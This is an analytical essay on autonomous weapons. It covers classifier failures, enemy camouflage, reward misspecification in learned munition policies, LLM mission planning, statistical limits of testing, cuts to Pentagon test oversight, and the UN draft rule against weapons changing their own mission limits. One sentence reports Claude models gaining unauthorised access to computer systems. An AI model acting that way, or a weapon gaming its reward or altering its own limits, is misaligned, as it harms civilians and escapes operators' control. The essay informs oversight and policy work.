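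A change of viewpoint can impair detection even more than camouflage. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) gave a detector the simpler task of finding any vehicle in infrared images from drones. After training on three collections of images, it scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth from drones flying only 5 to 20 metres up.

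Part of that drop occurred because the fifth collection is harder. Adding real infrared images from it to the training data raised the score to 52.3, still well below 63.3. The gap between 25.6 and 52.3 is therefore the fairest measure of how much unfamiliarity lowered the score, and it is about half of what the detector could have achieved. A munition that searches from high up and then dives goes through a comparable change of height within seconds.

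Not every change matters this much, and it is hard to guess which ones do. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, recorded from drones over five kinds of terrain. ConvNeXt, one of ten recognition methods compared in the paper, named the type correctly in 96.0% of images when the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions. When the training and test images used different radar bands, its accuracy was 88.4%. When it was trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested in a city, a factory and woodland, its accuracy fell to 16.5%, and the best of the ten methods reached 33.6%. Random guessing would score 2.5%. A munition's classifier may not lose as much accuracy, because separating tanks from cars is easier than naming one type out of 40. But a commander who worried about a new radar band and ignored the move from open ground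 to a town would have overlooked the change that lowered accuracy far more in these tests.

Smaller changes matter too. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) reports average scores for finding landmines from drones that ranged from 29.3 at noon in May to 50.8 on January afternoons. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes detectors that abruptly lost their target after a thermal camera adjusted its own contrast. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues ran one general-purpose classifier on vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It identified 81%, 45% and 88% of them correctly, depending on the quality of the video, so the average of the three figures would poorly predict its accuracy on any one video.

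More training data from the right place would narrow these gaps, as Eker and colleagues showed. But an army needs that data before the war, from ground that an enemy may control, showing vehicles with the disguises the enemy will use once the war begins.

### Deception by an enemy

An enemy, unlike the weather, can look for a classifier's weak points and exploit them. An error rate measured in trials with ordinary vehicles therefore does not predict the error rate against an opponent who has had time to experiment. Concealment makes a classifier miss real targets, decoys make it accept false ones, and interference with the sensor can cause either error. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, includes electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations (changes to an image designed to cause errors) among the things a recognition system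 must withstand.

A deception that works in one place may work in others. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports on camouflage patterns designed to defeat vehicle detectors. The patterns still worked when the vehicles were pasted into pictures of other locations of the same general kind, with different weather and seasons. Edited photographs are weaker evidence than real vehicles in the field, but the result suggests that an enemy would not need a new pattern for every location.

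An enemy that hides its armour can also endanger civilians, even if the classifier treats civilian vehicles the same as before. In the earlier example of 10 armoured vehicles and 990 others, if hiding the armour cuts detection from 95% to 50%, the classifier makes 5 correct flags and the same 19.8 wrong ones, so only one flag in five is right. A munition that attacks the first match is then more likely to hit a civilian vehicle. The operator may have no sign of this, since an area with well-hidden tanks looks much like an area with few tanks.

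Armies used dummy tanks and camouflage netting to deceive enemy gunners long before classifiers existed, and such tricks still fool human observers. Observers who notice a trick can warn each other by radio, but identical munitions will keep making the same error until engineers change the software.

### Training goals met in the wrong way

Because designers cannot train software directly on what they want, they train it on something they can measure, and the software may score well in a way they did not want. Unlike an operator's badly worded instruction, this problem arises months or years earlier, in a laboratory, and the operator may never hear of it.

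The risk is greatest for a learned control policy, which is software that chooses a weapon's next action from its sensor data and that designers develop by trial and error in a simulator. After each simulated flight the policy receives a numerical reward, and training favours whatever behaviour earns the most on average. Imagine that designers award 1 point for hitting an armoured vehicle and deduct 1 point for hitting anything else. To discourage munitions from circling until their fuel runs out, they also deduct half a point for a flight with no attack. Near the end of its fuel, a munition has found one possible target, with probability *p* of being armoured. The average reward for attacking is

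*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

and the reward for holding back is −0.5. Attacking earns more whenever *p* exceeds 0.25. The designers meant to prevent idleness, and by doing so they trained the munition to attack vehicles that are three times as likely to be civilian as armoured. Nobody ever wrote down "25%" as a firing threshold, so a reviewer who searched the design documents for one would not find it.

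Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a similar effect in classifiers, using the same collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. He blanked out a square around the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The network still identified the type correctly 63.3% of the time. The backgrounds evidently contained something distinctive to each type, and because the training rewarded only correct names, a network could get much of the reward by using the ground around the vehicle.

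This shows that the background was enough to identify many vehicles, but not how much a network relies on the background when it is given the whole image. Shaya's test on new terrain comes closer to measuring that. There, the background made networks that had learned from whole images less accurate. They got 22.8% right, compared with 30.8% for networks that saw only the vehicle.

Shaya also tested a network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images, but the extra training did not fix the problem. With the vehicle blanked out, this network scored 67.5%, higher than the original network. On whole images, both networks scored about 91%, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the difference between them.

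A munition could acquire the same kind of fault. If most of the tanks in its training images stood in mud and most of the civilian vehicles stood on roads, it might do very well in trials on similar images and then classify a tractor in a wet field as a tank. Such a fault would be harder to find in a control policy than in a classifier, because the policy's own actions determine which images it receives next.

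### Several systems at once

Weapons that each behave as their designers intended can still produce an unintended result together. For example, an army might send ten identical munitions over one area, each attacking the highest-scoring match it can find without communicating with the others. If all ten see the same vehicles, they will all dive on the same one, even if it is a tractor mistaken for a target because of its odd silhouette. A trial with a single munition would not show that they would all attack the same vehicle.

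Communication between the munitions would let them spread out, but it would also let one munition's mistake reach the rest. If the software treated every shared report as separate evidence, a single false match passed among ten munitions could be counted as ten confirmations. The munitions that follow the first strike must also identify targets amid smoke, fire and hot wreckage, which the training images may not have included.

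The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of weapons. Ten munitions form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, not counting the enemy's systems. The munitions and an enemy's automatic air defences will also react to each other, and neither army can have tested its weapons against the other's software. Armies can avoid many of these interactions by sending each munition to a separate area or launching them at intervals, but they then lose some of the advantage of using many at once.

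### Learning that continues in service

In online learning, a weapon keeps adjusting its decision functions while it is in use. Critics sometimes understate the case for this, because data from the new location is the best known remedy for unfamiliar conditions. When Eker and colleagues added such data, the detector's score on the hardest collection doubled, and its score on the original collections rose slightly, from 63.3 to 63.8.

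But those researchers had correct labels for the new images and tested the result before anyone relied on it. A reusable armed drone that learned during its missions would usually have to use its own classifications as labels. If it wrongly classified a tractor as armoured and learned from that image, it would give the next tractor a higher score as an armoured vehicle. Bad labels did harm even in the laboratory. One method that Eker and colleagues tried for generating extra training images sometimes moved the vehicles, so the labels no longer pointed to the right places. Adding those images reduced the detector's score from 50.8 to 46.3 on one of the two unfamiliar collections and from 25.6 to 21.1 on the other.

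Training on correctly labelled data can improve a system in one respect and worsen it in another. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, extra training on civilian drone footage raised their best detector's score on images taken from the air from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9.

In a less obvious example, Shaya found that networks trained on 40 types of vehicle, seen only from a shallow angle of 15°, could identify 22.4% of them at a steep 60°. He then added steep-angle images of only 30 of the types to the training. Accuracy at the steep angle rose to 68.6% for those 30 types but fell to 9.0% for the other ten. The networks labelled nearly nine in ten images of those ten types as one of the 30. Shaya attributes this to the networks treating the steep angle itself as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30.

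All three groups retrained their software in a laboratory and then measured where its performance had worsened, so the results are not direct evidence about online learning. They do show that an update can raise a system's average performance and still make it worse at particular tasks. If a weapon updated itself between attacks, nobody would have measured these losses before the next attack.

Freezing the software after testing prevents this, but it removes only one of the causes. The classifier still has whatever shortcuts it learned in training, and the weapon still encounters unfamiliar terrain, enemy deception and other weapons in the same airspace. The classifier's performance may even decline as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

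A weapon with no trained components, such as Harpy, which matches radar signals against a fixed library, cannot have learned shortcuts during training. But its operator can define the target too broadly, its receiver can misread a signal, an enemy can imitate a radar, and several such weapons can dive on the same transmitter. An assurance that a weapon cannot learn or rewrite its own software is therefore weak evidence that it will hit what its operator intends.

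### When a language model plans the mission

In all these examples a person chose the mission parameters, but a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could choose them instead. A commander might type an order to keep enemy armour away from the bridge until dawn, and the model would turn it into target types, a search area, a launch time and a number of munitions.

This could reduce the problem of instructions that don't capture the commander's intent, because a model can take in context that a form with four boxes leaves out, such as a report that refugees are using the road. But the commander then depends on how the model interprets "keep away", which could mean destroying vehicles or only blocking their route. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same order can produce different plans. A plan's quality is also much harder to measure than a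 classifier's accuracy. A tester can check a classifier's answer against the vehicle's true identity, but a plan has no single correct answer, so it is hard even to define an error rate. And if a model reads field reports and intercepted messages, the enemy could deceive it with text as well as images.

How much this matters depends on when the model plans the mission. If it drafts the parameters before launch and an officer reviews them, the officer can see on a map whether the search area includes a village. If the model can change the area or target type while the munitions are in the air, they may carry out a different mission from the one the operator forecast at launch.

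Anthropic, the American company that develops the language model Claude, had a contract dispute with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. During the dispute, on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons need safeguards that nobody has yet built. He wrote that the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not reject them on principle. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department had not accepted. In a later statement, Anthropic repeated the judgement and said that using current models in this way "would endanger America's warfighters and civilians".

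A supplier that calls its own product unfit is somewhat credible, because it risks losing a customer. But neither statement gives an error rate or describes a test, and both concern the models of early 2026. In July 2026 Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models, general-purpose systems, not weapons, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

The company's refusal is also narrower than it may seem. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets, and he describes the weapons in use in Ukraine as partially autonomous. A loitering munition that a soldier launches at a category of targets could count as either. He also writes that the department already uses Claude extensively for work including operational planning.

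*Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (ARY News) reports that Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department does not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he asked for permission to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". If a language model chose the target type and the area, and an officer approved the launch after a glance at the plan, the department could still say that a human had been involved.

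## What testing can and cannot show

The rates of 95% and 2% in the munition example came from hypothetical trials. Real trials produce a count, such as 300 flights with no wrong attack. Testers can then work out which error rates would make that count implausible, but not the weapon's true error rate. The arithmetic is simple, and an army could afford enough flights to test for the error rates that matter most with a loitering munition. It is much harder to make those flights resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon.

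### From trials to a failure rate

Testers first have to decide what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure. For the munition, a trial might be one flight, and a failure might be an attack on anything but an armoured vehicle. A trial could also be one civilian vehicle passing under the camera. A classifier that wrongly accepts 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 will accept at least one on about 18% of flights if the camera sees 200 of them per flight.

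Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A bad weapon is unlikely to survive a long series, so a clean series is evidence against high failure rates. To exclude a failure rate *p* with confidence *C*, testers make the series long enough that a weapon that bad would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

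(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need 2,995. For small failure rates, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

A single failure makes the test much longer. A weapon can pass a test that tolerates one failure either by never failing or by failing exactly once, so the condition becomes

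(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

and for a rate of 0.1% the required number rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. Testers must choose the permitted number of failures in advance. If they plan 2,995 flights, see one failure and then extend the series to 4,740, a weapon that fails 0.1% of the time gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing is nearly 8% instead of 5%.

"95% confidence" means that a weapon that fails just often enough to be unacceptable has about a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a defence ministry gave twenty designs 299 flights each, and every design really failed 1% of the time, it could expect one of them to finish without a failure and pass. Good weapons can also be rejected. One with a true failure rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of failing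 at least once in 2,995 flights.

In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, an army that set "reasonable certainty" at 95% would need a classifier that wrongly accepts no more than 1 in 400 civilian vehicles. By the formula, testers could support that limit by running the classifier on 1,197 civilian vehicles without a wrong match. If only two armoured vehicles remained, the limit would be 1 in 2,000 and the test would need 5,990 civilian vehicles. Tests of this size are manageable because an aircraft can fly the camera and software over ordinary traffic without releasing a weapon.

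### How an enemy undermines the numbers

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match real use, and the system stays the same. Testers can violate any of these conditions by accident, and an enemy who adapts will do so deliberately.

If testers reach 300 trials by flying over the same 10 tractors 30 times each, the trials are not independent, because a classifier that gets a tractor right once will probably get it right again. If results for the same tractor have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + 29 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent trials. Nineteen trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above roughly 15%, whereas 300 independent trials would exclude rates above roughly 1%. In war, the enemy creates the same dependence by building more of any decoy that works, and a hundred launches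 may then share one cause of failure.

A deeper problem is that test results depend on the test conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The enemy partly controls the munition's environment. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of ordinary tractors but 20% of tractors that the enemy has fitted with a wooden barrel and netting. If the enemy disguises one tractor in ten this way, the overall rate becomes 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. That is more than twenty times the rate accurately measured in trials with ordinary tractors.

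When engineers change a weapon's software, the earlier trials describe only the old version. Some of that evidence may still be useful if the change is small. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. An army that updated its classifier monthly and wanted fresh evidence each time that the failure rate was below 0.1% would need about 100 failure-free flights a day.

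The US directive on autonomous weapons requires them to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" (quoted in *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux's 2026 study for the US Army War College). Testers can try to meet this requirement by having a team play the enemy and study the weapon between flights. This makes the later flights more realistic, but they are no longer repetitions of one trial, so a formula that assumes repeated trials does not apply to the total. Such a test best measures how much effort it takes to defeat the weapon. If a skilled team needed nine days to find a decoy that worked, for example, a commander can use that result while remembering that a real enemy may have months.

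### Failure rates too low to measure

The same arithmetic limited what testing could show in civil aviation decades ago. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of such a system would take, on average, 1.1 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

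Butler and Finelli then examined a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from faults already found and repaired. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault at ten inputs per second would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause failures most often first, and the remaining ones take increasingly long to appear.

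Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program has run for *t₀* hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion of it should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. A 50% chance of a billion further hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, and any greater confidence must rest on grounds other than the test results.

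The reasons manufacturers usually give for confidence in a weapon add little to the test results. One is a good record with earlier products. If a company's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or 6/7 after five successes. Another is redundancy, where two teams write separate programs in the hope that they will fail on different inputs. In experiments, this helped, but much less than it would have if the programs failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. So if 299 clean trials show that each of a munition's two classifiers errs less than 1% of the time, testers cannot multiply the two rates and claim that both err together less than once in 10,000.

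*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, using the US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

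One answer is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, which would need about a million miles. He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Kalra and Paddock accept that a few million failure-free miles could demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes. Weapon testers can similarly count wrong matches on flights without a warhead. But wrong matches are a poorer guide to deaths than crashes are, because the number of people near a wrongly chosen vehicle depends on the place, while a car has its seat belts wherever it goes.

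What testing can show depends on the system, the evidence testers can collect about it and the money they can spend. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers credit them with setting a fixed limit on what any test can demonstrate, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had set no such limit, and they call it absurd to claim that one would suit every system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

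These limits matter less for a loitering munition than people who cite them against autonomous weapons tend to assume. Nobody expects a munition to err only once in a billion hours, and testers can check a claimed error rate of 0.1% with thousands of flights rather than millions of years of testing. Butler and Finelli also identified an exception to their argument. If a system received one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, testers could check the system against the aviation target in 16 days. Butler and Finelli considered this unrealistic for the real-time systems they had in mind, because slow systems usually take longer to test per input. But a munition decides to attack at most once per flight, so it resembles the slow system if testers can reproduce a whole flight quickly.

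The classic limits do apply to rare disasters, such as a fault that makes every copy of a munition attack the army's own vehicles at once. A commander might reasonably want the chance of that to be below one in a million per launch, and the formula requires about 3 million test flights without that fault. Nobody will fly that many with real aircraft, but a computer could simulate them.

### What simulated flights can add

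In a simulated trial, a computer generates what the munition's camera would see, passes the images to the real classifier, and moves the simulated munition according to the software's response. Thousands of flights can run in parallel. Testers can put an ambulance beside a tank without endangering anyone, and they know what every object is because they placed it.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but that doubts about the test harness and the test oracle then become more important. The harness is the equipment and software that run the trials, and the oracle determines whether each answer was correct. With a munition, I would worry more about the harness, because it has to imitate wet paint, engine heat, dust and a cheap camera's faults well enough that the classifier responds as it would outdoors.

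Testers can use paired trials to measure how well a simulator matches real flights. They fly the munition over a range, rebuild the same flight in the simulator with the same vehicles and light, and compare the classifier's outputs for each vehicle. Comparing average error rates is not enough, because the simulator and the range might both show 2% errors but on entirely different vehicles. The simulator would then be useless for predicting which vehicles are at risk.

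The number of paired trials also limits what simulation can prove. Suppose a million simulated flights produce no failures, and 299 real flights each end the same way as their simulated counterparts. The real failure rate can be no higher than the simulated rate plus the rate at which simulation and reality disagree. The million flights show that the simulated rate is close to zero, but the 299 matching pairs rule out only a disagreement rate of 1% or more. Testers can therefore claim only that the real failure rate is below about 1%, which the 299 real flights would have supported without a simulator. To support a stronger claim, they need reasons to trust the simulator in conditions where they have not checked it. Knowledge of optics and heat can provide some. Comparing the classifier's numerical scores for each vehicle can also help, because closely matching scores are stronger evidence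 than two matching pass results.

When some errors do occur, simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed. With 1,000 real vehicles and an error rate of 2%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.44 percentage points. Testers could instead estimate the error rate from a very large number of simulated vehicles and correct it by the average difference between real and simulated results in 1,000 paired trials. If simulation and reality disagree on 0.5% of vehicles, the standard error falls to 0.22 points, the same as testing four times as many real vehicles without simulation. If they disagree on 3%, it rises to 0.55 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone.

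The 2026 experiments with artificial images give some reason for caution about simulated tests. In one study, such images recovered only part of the performance lost to camouflage, and in another they lowered a detector's score. This evidence is indirect because both teams used the images to train detectors, not to estimate error rates. Unrealistic images can still be useful for training, but a simulated error rate has to match how often the classifier actually fails.

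The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wants the Pentagon to make more use of such models. In a review of weapons testing policy, GAO recommended involving testers in acquisition strategies and testing in repeated rounds with "digital twins", computer models of a particular system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. If engineers updated a twin with data from every real flight, they would gradually build up the paired trials needed to establish its credibility.

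### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random trials cover easy cases. A munition might mistake tractors for tanks only when the sun is low behind a wet field, a combination that occurs on 1 flight in 2,000. A test of 2,995 random flights would miss this fault about 22% of the time. Testers can instead start from a simulated flight in which a tractor scored just under the threshold for a tank, change the light or the ground slightly, keep any change that raises the score, and repeat. They may find the fault within a few dozen flights.

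Such a search needs a gradual signal to follow. Littlewood and Strigini observe that ordinary software usually offers none, since it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some stress becomes too great. A classifier is easier to search than a timer or a navigation program because its score often rises before it crosses the threshold.

One failure on a real range proves that a weakness exists, and no number of successes can disprove it. Engineers can then try to repair the weakness, and commanders can avoid the conditions that trigger it. But the number of failures found in testing does not show how often they will happen in use, because that also depends on how common those conditions are. If 20 of 200 test flights in fog end in a wrong attack, the failure rate in fog is about 10%. If the army expects 1% of its flights to take place in fog, those failures add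 about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A random sample of 200 flights would have included only about two in fog and would probably have missed the problem. The 10% figure is the safer one to give a commander, because an enemy who learns of the weakness can wait for fog before moving.

When a search for failures finds nothing, the weapon may be sound or the search may have been poor. Testers can check the search by planting known faults in a copy of the software and counting how many it finds, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Searches in simulation also tend to turn up failures caused by defects in the simulator. For example, the software may mistake a tractor for a tank only because the simulator drew the tractor's shadow wrongly. Testers therefore have to reproduce each failure outdoors before they count it.

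An enemy will use decoys and look for other ways to make the weapon fail, so a deliberate search for failures resembles the wartime threat more closely than random sampling does. Sensible testing would use random trials to estimate the error rate under stated conditions, and deliberate searches to find where those conditions should end. This requires people who understand classifiers, electronic warfare and statistics, and someone outside the weapon's programme to decide when there has been enough testing.

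### Who does the testing

In the United States, the manufacturer and the military programme office test a weapon during development. Each service's own test organisation then runs operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office, oversees those tests and reports to Congress.

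The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and, according to Deveraux, systems that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It refers to "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but doesn't specify the maximum rate (*p*) or the confidence level (*C*) that testers need to calculate the number of trials (*n*). Whoever approves the test plan therefore effectively decides how safe the weapon has to be.

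On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he cited "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that he said slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Published figures for the cut differ because they use different baselines. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The memo allowed 30 civilians and 15 military staff, a reduction of about half. The limit of 30 civilians is a 76% cut from the 126 authorised civilian posts reported in GAO's audit.

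GAO published the audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), on 30 June 2026. Citing it, Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had partially recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The civilian and military posts in Hegseth's memo also total 45, so this may not have been much of a recovery. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some of that fall came from programmes that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had cancelled, rather than from the cuts.

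Two of GAO's other findings matter more for autonomous weapons. The office's remaining staff said they lacked some expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and false signals an enemy would use against a weapon's sensors. As of February 2026, the office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual acquisition steps. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The end of a support contract had also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it identified no case of this, according to Military Times.

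Former officials told Defense One, in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), that the staff cut might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for a truck or a radio, which the services have tested for generations. A second opinion matters more for a trained classifier, because a clean series of trials can mean little if the same ten tractors appeared in all of them, and a service that wants its weapon quickly has little reason to check whether they did. Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Fielding a weapon early produces data from real conditions that no test range can fully supply, but those data may be incomplete because nobody may be able to reach a wreck in combat to find out whether it was a tank.

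The Pentagon's responsible AI division is also understaffed. A GAO report of 14 October 2026, described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A working council meant to share advice between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

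By August 2026 DOT&E had also removed its annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), critics call this part of an effort to reduce oversight. A defence official had told another outlet that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. This concern has some force for autonomous weapons, because a table of error rates by weather and terrain would show an enemy where to hide. But it is a weaker reason to withdraw every report, including those that had been public for years, when the office could have withheld only the sensitive tables. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted copies of the removed reports and the office's oversight lists online (POGO, 2026), but it cannot do the same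 for reports that the office releases only to cardholders.

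## The proposed rule against weapons changing their own mission limits

A rule under discussion at the United Nations would forbid a weapon from changing its own mission parameters without a human decision. If a loitering munition could give itself a larger search area or a new type of target after testing, neither the test report nor the operator's order would describe what it was doing.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, are discussing the proposed rule. From 2024 to 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a few states can remove a sentence that most others want.

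### From "evolution" to paragraph 7C

The worry behind the rule is older than these drafts. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee opposed fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to change their own operating rules, especially on engaging targets. A Chinese working paper of 2022 listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons. One was "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Another was that nobody could stop the weapon, so a weapon that learned but still obeyed an abort signal might not have fit the description.

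In 2026, governments argued over the version of the rule in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft that the chair kept revising between meetings. Under paragraph 7C of its Box III, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The paragraph explicitly covers changes through "real-time machine learning" but, unlike the Chinese paper, doesn't treat learning as objectionable in itself.

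The clause then moved and changed several times. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the successive texts. The chair described most of them when he opened the group's final session on 31 August, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. The table tracks the clause through these texts, along with the words "predictable" and "reliable", which were in a separate paragraph.

| Text | Place of the clause | Substance of the clause | "Predictable" and "reliable" |
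|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Box III, 7C | No significant modification by the system without human intervention | Absent |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36 | Only a human can change target and mission parameters | Present, qualified by "adequately" |
| Chair's suggestions, debated 1 and 2 September | Paragraph 38(c) | No such modification unless a human carries it out or authorises it | Present, without the qualifier |
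| Revised draft, 3 September | Paragraph 37(d) | "Material" replaces vaguer terms | Present, with added explanation |
| Report adopted overnight, 4 to 5 September | Probably paragraph 36(d) | Still there hours before adoption | Removed |

### What the words cover

The December text does not define "mission parameters". The obvious candidates are the limits listed in the neighbouring paragraph, 7B, which are types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. But a munition has other settings that matter just as much, such as the score above which its classifier accepts a match. If the munition lowered that threshold by itself, it would still search for armoured vehicles in the same area for the same length of time, but it would mistake more tractors for them. The mention of machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to cover such changes, because learning alters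 how software judges an image, not the limits in an operator's order. It would be safer for the term to cover any setting that the operator relied on when deciding to launch.

The word "significantly" is sensible because, without it, a munition that corrected its estimate of its own position by a few metres might break the rule. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers nevertheless objected to the word in January. The objection is understandable. A munition that extended its 10 km square by 100 metres along one side would enlarge its search area by only 1%, but the extra strip could contain a school. Small changes also add up. Ten successive extensions of 5% each would enlarge the area by 63%, and the clause does not specify whether to judge them one at a time or together.

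On 2 September the United Kingdom argued for the word "material" in a related clause on legal reviews, because the lawyers who review weapons know that standard better (United Nations, 2026). The next day the chair said he had used "material" throughout the revised draft because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous (United Nations, 2026). The transcripts of these meetings were produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records.

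"Material" is an improvement if states give it its usual legal sense, in which a fact is material when it could have affected a decision. A change would then be material if the operator might have refused to launch had they known of it. The strip with the school would count as material, however narrow it was. Nobody at the meeting offered this definition, though, and a government could just as easily take "material" to mean "large".

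The clause covers changes made "by the system", which leaves out most faults. If a munition's clock runs slow and it keeps searching into minute 61, it has not modified its 60-minute limit. A state could therefore comply with paragraph 7C while fielding munitions that regularly overran their time limits.

### When a person has to decide

The hardest phrase to interpret in the December text is "human intervention", because it could mean that a person approves each change as it happens or approves a range of changes before launch. The version delegates debated on 1 September was clearer. It prohibited modification "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

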